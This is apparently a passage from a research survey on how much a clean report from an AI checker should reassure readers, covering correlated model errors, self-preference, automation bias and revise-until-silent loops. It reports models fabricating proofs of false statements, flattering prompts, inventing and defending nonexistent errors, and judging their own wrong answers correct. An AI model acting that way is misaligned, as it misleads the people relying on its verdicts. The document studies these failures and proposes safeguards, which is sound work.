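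Picking models from different families helped little. When the researchers inferred each model's verdict from its internal activity, the correlation between models was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another way of reading the activity, the share was slightly higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Each model's error rate matters at least as much as whether the two models are related.

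Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula turns this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges who agreed would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some questions were ambiguous enough that people also disagreed about them, so a few of these errors may be defensible. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, more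 accurate pairs agreed more often.

Models seem to complement one another better when they have to search a whole paper. In Litvak's test, the eleven systems together found 93 of the 100 planted errors, compared with 71 for the best one, while running the same model three times found nothing new. But the systems still tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have found all 100.

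*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. The study is small, and its records of the same-model reviews don't include the raw output.

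### When a model helped to write the text

If a model wrote part of the post, a clean report from the same model deserves less trust. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six models answer questions about medical images and then judge wrong answers from all six, with the source of each answer hidden. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than the others', with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times higher after adjusting for how readily each model accepted answers in general and how convincing each wrong answer was.

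If even the smallest of these ratios applied to the checker in the example, its odds of missing an error would rise from about 0.67 to about 1.53, so it would miss 61% of the errors instead of 40%. A clean report would then raise the chance that the whole post is right from 0.21 to only 0.39. The models in this study were small and the task was visual, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for a large model checking prose.

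Experiments with text support the same conclusion, though less consistently. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models on average failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the text came from elsewhere. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake often prompted a correction, so the models had the necessary knowledge. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models judge mathematical solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble finding errors in its own work. GPT-5 did not have this weakness, and it also had the most trouble with Gemini's solutions.

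Opening a new chat doesn't reliably help. In Song's experiment, the same model scored 28.6% when reviewing in a fresh session and 27.1% when reviewing in the original conversation, on a measure that combines recall and precision. Chance could explain that difference.

Models also tend to give higher overall ratings to papers that models helped to write. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that reviews written with a model's help gave such papers 0.63 points more than human reviews did, compared with 0.25 points more for papers by people alone. The gap could arise without favouritism, because model-assisted reviews tend to give middling scores, which helps weak papers most. *LLM-REVal* (2025) has somewhat better evidence of a bias. Human judges compared the 15 pairs of papers in which model reviewers had most strongly preferred the machine-written one. They chose the human-written paper in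 56.7% of their judgements and the machine-written one in 33.3%. But because these were the most extreme pairs, some reversal was likely even without a bias.

### Prompts that presume the answer

A model may also argue for a false statement if the prompt presents it as true. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered 501 competition problems so that each asked for a proof of something false. GPT-5, the best of eleven models, produced a supposed proof 29% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70% of the time. The problem was worse on difficult questions. Among the proof problems, GPT-5 "proved" the false version 21% of the time when it could solve the original and 47% of the time when it could not. This is worrying for anyone checking research, because difficult proofs most need a second opinion.

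When Petrov and colleagues told the models to check the statement before trying to prove it, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell by 34 points. No method they tried removed the problem entirely.

Some newer models have largely stopped doing this. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes a similar test with false research claims. In the test's August 2026 edition, none of GPT-6 Astra's 168 answers claimed a proof; 77 identified the claim as false, and the other 91 said that it could not find a proof. But Gemini 4 Argon scored between 40% and 54% on the three latest editions, and no open-weight model scored above 66.7%, the score a model would get by always declining to answer.

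A prompt can also lead a model to report errors that don't exist. In *I asked ChatGPT to look at a proof, here's what happened*, Karagila describes asking the free version of ChatGPT 5.2 to find the mistake in an "incorrect proof". The proof came from a set theory paper that Karagila had written with two colleagues and that a journal had accepted. ChatGPT responded that one step relied on a false statement. When Karagila replied that the proof contained no such step, ChatGPT agreed but placed the mistake elsewhere, and it defended the new objection until the free allowance ran out. On another day, Karagila asked it to analyse the proof without suggesting that anything was wrong, and it answered that the proof seemed to hold up.

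The answer to the neutral prompt was right in this case, but the two conversations show that a reader can learn little from a verdict without seeing the prompt. A clean report is weaker evidence when the prompt was "please confirm that this proof is correct" than when it was "list every step that doesn't follow".

### Do people check less after a machine has passed the text?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes following wrong advice from overlooking a problem the machine did not flag. The second error is the main danger with a clean report.

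Proofreading is a close parallel. In one experiment, 65 university students edited a business letter in Word 2003, some with the spelling and grammar checker on and some with it off. The letter contained errors that the software didn't flag. With the software on, students with strong verbal skills missed nearly twice as many of these errors and did no better than weaker students. Both groups also spoiled correct passages by following false alarms. *But spell checker always corrects witch words eye misspelled*, a study of 64 college students, found that a spell checker reduced spelling errors but not confusions such as "witch" for "which". Poor spellers were more likely than good ones to say they put less effort into spelling when they had the software.

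Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a similar experiment with 29 developers, who carried out 72 reviews of short programs with planted faults. Some started from a review by ChatGPT, which had found 42% of the faults on average, and others started from nothing. Both groups found a median of 50%. If the developers had searched as hard as before and added their own findings to ChatGPT's, they might have reached roughly

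1 − 0.58 × 0.5 = 71%,

although the real figure would be lower if ChatGPT found mostly the obvious faults. Instead, they tended to stay on the lines that ChatGPT had commented on. The developers also saved no time.

The largest effects come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports on an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A clean report could have a smaller effect, because these radiologists were following an explicit wrong answer.

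Effort and incentives seem to matter too. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions, and they corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the bias was much weaker or absent in studies of experts doing their normal work, and suggests that many other participants had no reason to be careful. A researcher who plans to build on a theorem has a much stronger reason to be careful than someone skimming a forum post.

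None of these experiments tested research claims, so it is unknown how much less closely a reader examines a safety paper after seeing a clean report. The NeurIPS reviewing experiment may provide the first good evidence, because it includes a group of reviewers working without AI, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026).

### Revising until the checker is silent

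Authors rarely publish the first report. They run the checker, change the text and run it again until it reports no problems. How much the final report should reassure a reader depends on what they changed.

Suppose the 30-claim post's author corrects every error that the checker flags. About 2% of the claims are still wrong, so the chance that all 30 are right is 0.98³⁰, or 0.55. If the author instead rewords each flagged claim until the flag disappears, all the original errors remain and the chance is still 0.21. If the author corrects half of the flagged errors and rewords the rest, the chance is 0.34. The reader sees the same clean report in all three cases, and running the same checker again would not distinguish them.

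An author can remove a flag without fixing the problem, and without intending to deceive anyone. A checker might flag "the rate fell by 5%" because the tables show a fall of 5 percentage points, and the author, in a hurry, changes it to "the rate fell noticeably". The flag disappears because the sentence no longer contains a number to check. An author may also delete an intermediate step in a proof that a model flagged as unjustified, which makes the gap larger but harder to spot.

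Language models add another problem because their reports can vary between runs. Suppose a text has one error and the checker has an independent 60% chance of flagging it on each run. An author who changes nothing and runs the checker up to five times has a 92% chance of getting at least one clean report. If the author treats the earlier flags as false alarms, they may sincerely believe that the clean report shows the text is correct.

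AI agents can repeat these cycles of checking and revision without human review. Jin and colleagues had models revise their answers over five rounds, using their own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, 67–96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but judged correct by the model, and at most 6% had been corrected. Such loops can do better in mathematics. When Petrov and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-4B, repeatedly check and refine its answers, the share of false theorems for which it produced supposed proofs fell from 55.5% to 43.1%.

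The problem is smaller when fixing the error is the only easy way to clear a checker's warning. A program that recomputes a column total will report a mismatch until the numbers agree. An author could still make them agree by changing a correct number, but a reader can at least compare the new table with the data.

### When an imperfect check is better than none

One can object that this standard is too high, because most forum posts have no referee and an imperfect check should be better than nothing. The calculation partly supports this objection. A clean report raises the chance that a claim is right whenever the checker flags wrong claims more often than sound ones, which is a very easy condition to meet.

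*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors inserted into a manuscript. A checker with 60% recall on similar errors would find more, even if readers stopped looking for errors themselves.

However, the argument assumes that the checker either adds to the reader's own efforts or replaces something worse. Suppose a reader working alone finds half of the unstated assumptions that matter in a proof, and the checker finds a tenth. If they work independently, together they miss 45%. If the reader stops looking because of the clean report, they miss 90%, and the reader would have been better off without the checker. Whether a check helps therefore depends on which errors people stop looking for. The same reader might sensibly leave the arithmetic to a program that finds nearly every slip.

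False alarms can also do harm if authors act on them without understanding them, as the students did with their business letters. And an imperfect checker is worse than no check if the author only rewords the text to avoid being flagged, because all the errors remain and readers have a new reason to overlook them. I think the case for running an imperfect checker is strong when the author investigates each flag and the reader keeps reading critically.

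### Saying more than "no errors found"

An author can limit over-trust by stating what the checker examined. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), programmers used a tool that highlighted doubtful parts of AI-written code. Several of them assumed that code without highlights was correct, although the tool could not highlight missing code. A report that marks each claim as "checked", "not checked" or "undecided" shows readers which unflagged claims were examined. KAPPA does something similar for theorems by giving conditional and unfinished results separate verdicts.

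Such a list also helps readers decide where to spend their time. Suppose that, of the 30 claims, a script recomputed 12 and would have found any error in them, the language model checked 10, and nobody checked 8. The chance that everything is right is then about

1 × 0.979¹⁰ × 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.54,

almost the same as for the single clean report on all 30. But now the reader knows that most of the doubt concerns eight claims, and confirming those would raise the chance to 0.81.

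Evidence that readers can rerun is better still, because they no longer have to trust the author's account of the check. It might be a script with its data, or a Lean file that puts the formal statement next to the original sentence so readers can check that the two match. But it has to be easy to use. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, and can increase it otherwise. A two-line calculation meets that condition, but a ten-page argument by a language model may impress readers without helping them check the answer. An author who reports a model's verdict can at least attach the prompt and the model version, which *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* recommends that conferences disclose for their own tools.

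Publishing the checker's measured recall lets readers do the calculation at the start of this section, but a single overall figure can mislead them. The 60% for the GPT-5 checker combines 67% for mathematics and formulas with 54% for cross-references. A figure that is too optimistic could also discourage people from checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer that could look up each line of a draft. When told that 3% of the lines were wrong instead of the true 30%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups. This is not direct evidence about people, but it is a good reason not to tell a second AI checker that the text has already passed.

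A reader can also test a model's reliability without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and two models that both do so share an error. Depending on the dataset, this test caught 30–78% of the false claims that two models both accepted. It missed the rest because at least one of the models had also rejected the true version, so that model's answers were consistent.

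None of these measures shows how the author arrived at a clean report. Readers need a log of every run, every flag and how the author responded to it. The log would show whether "fell by 5%" became "fell by 5 percentage points" or "fell noticeably". Referees should probably see the log only after writing down their own concerns, as Tufano and colleagues suggest for automated code reviews, so that it doesn't determine where they look.
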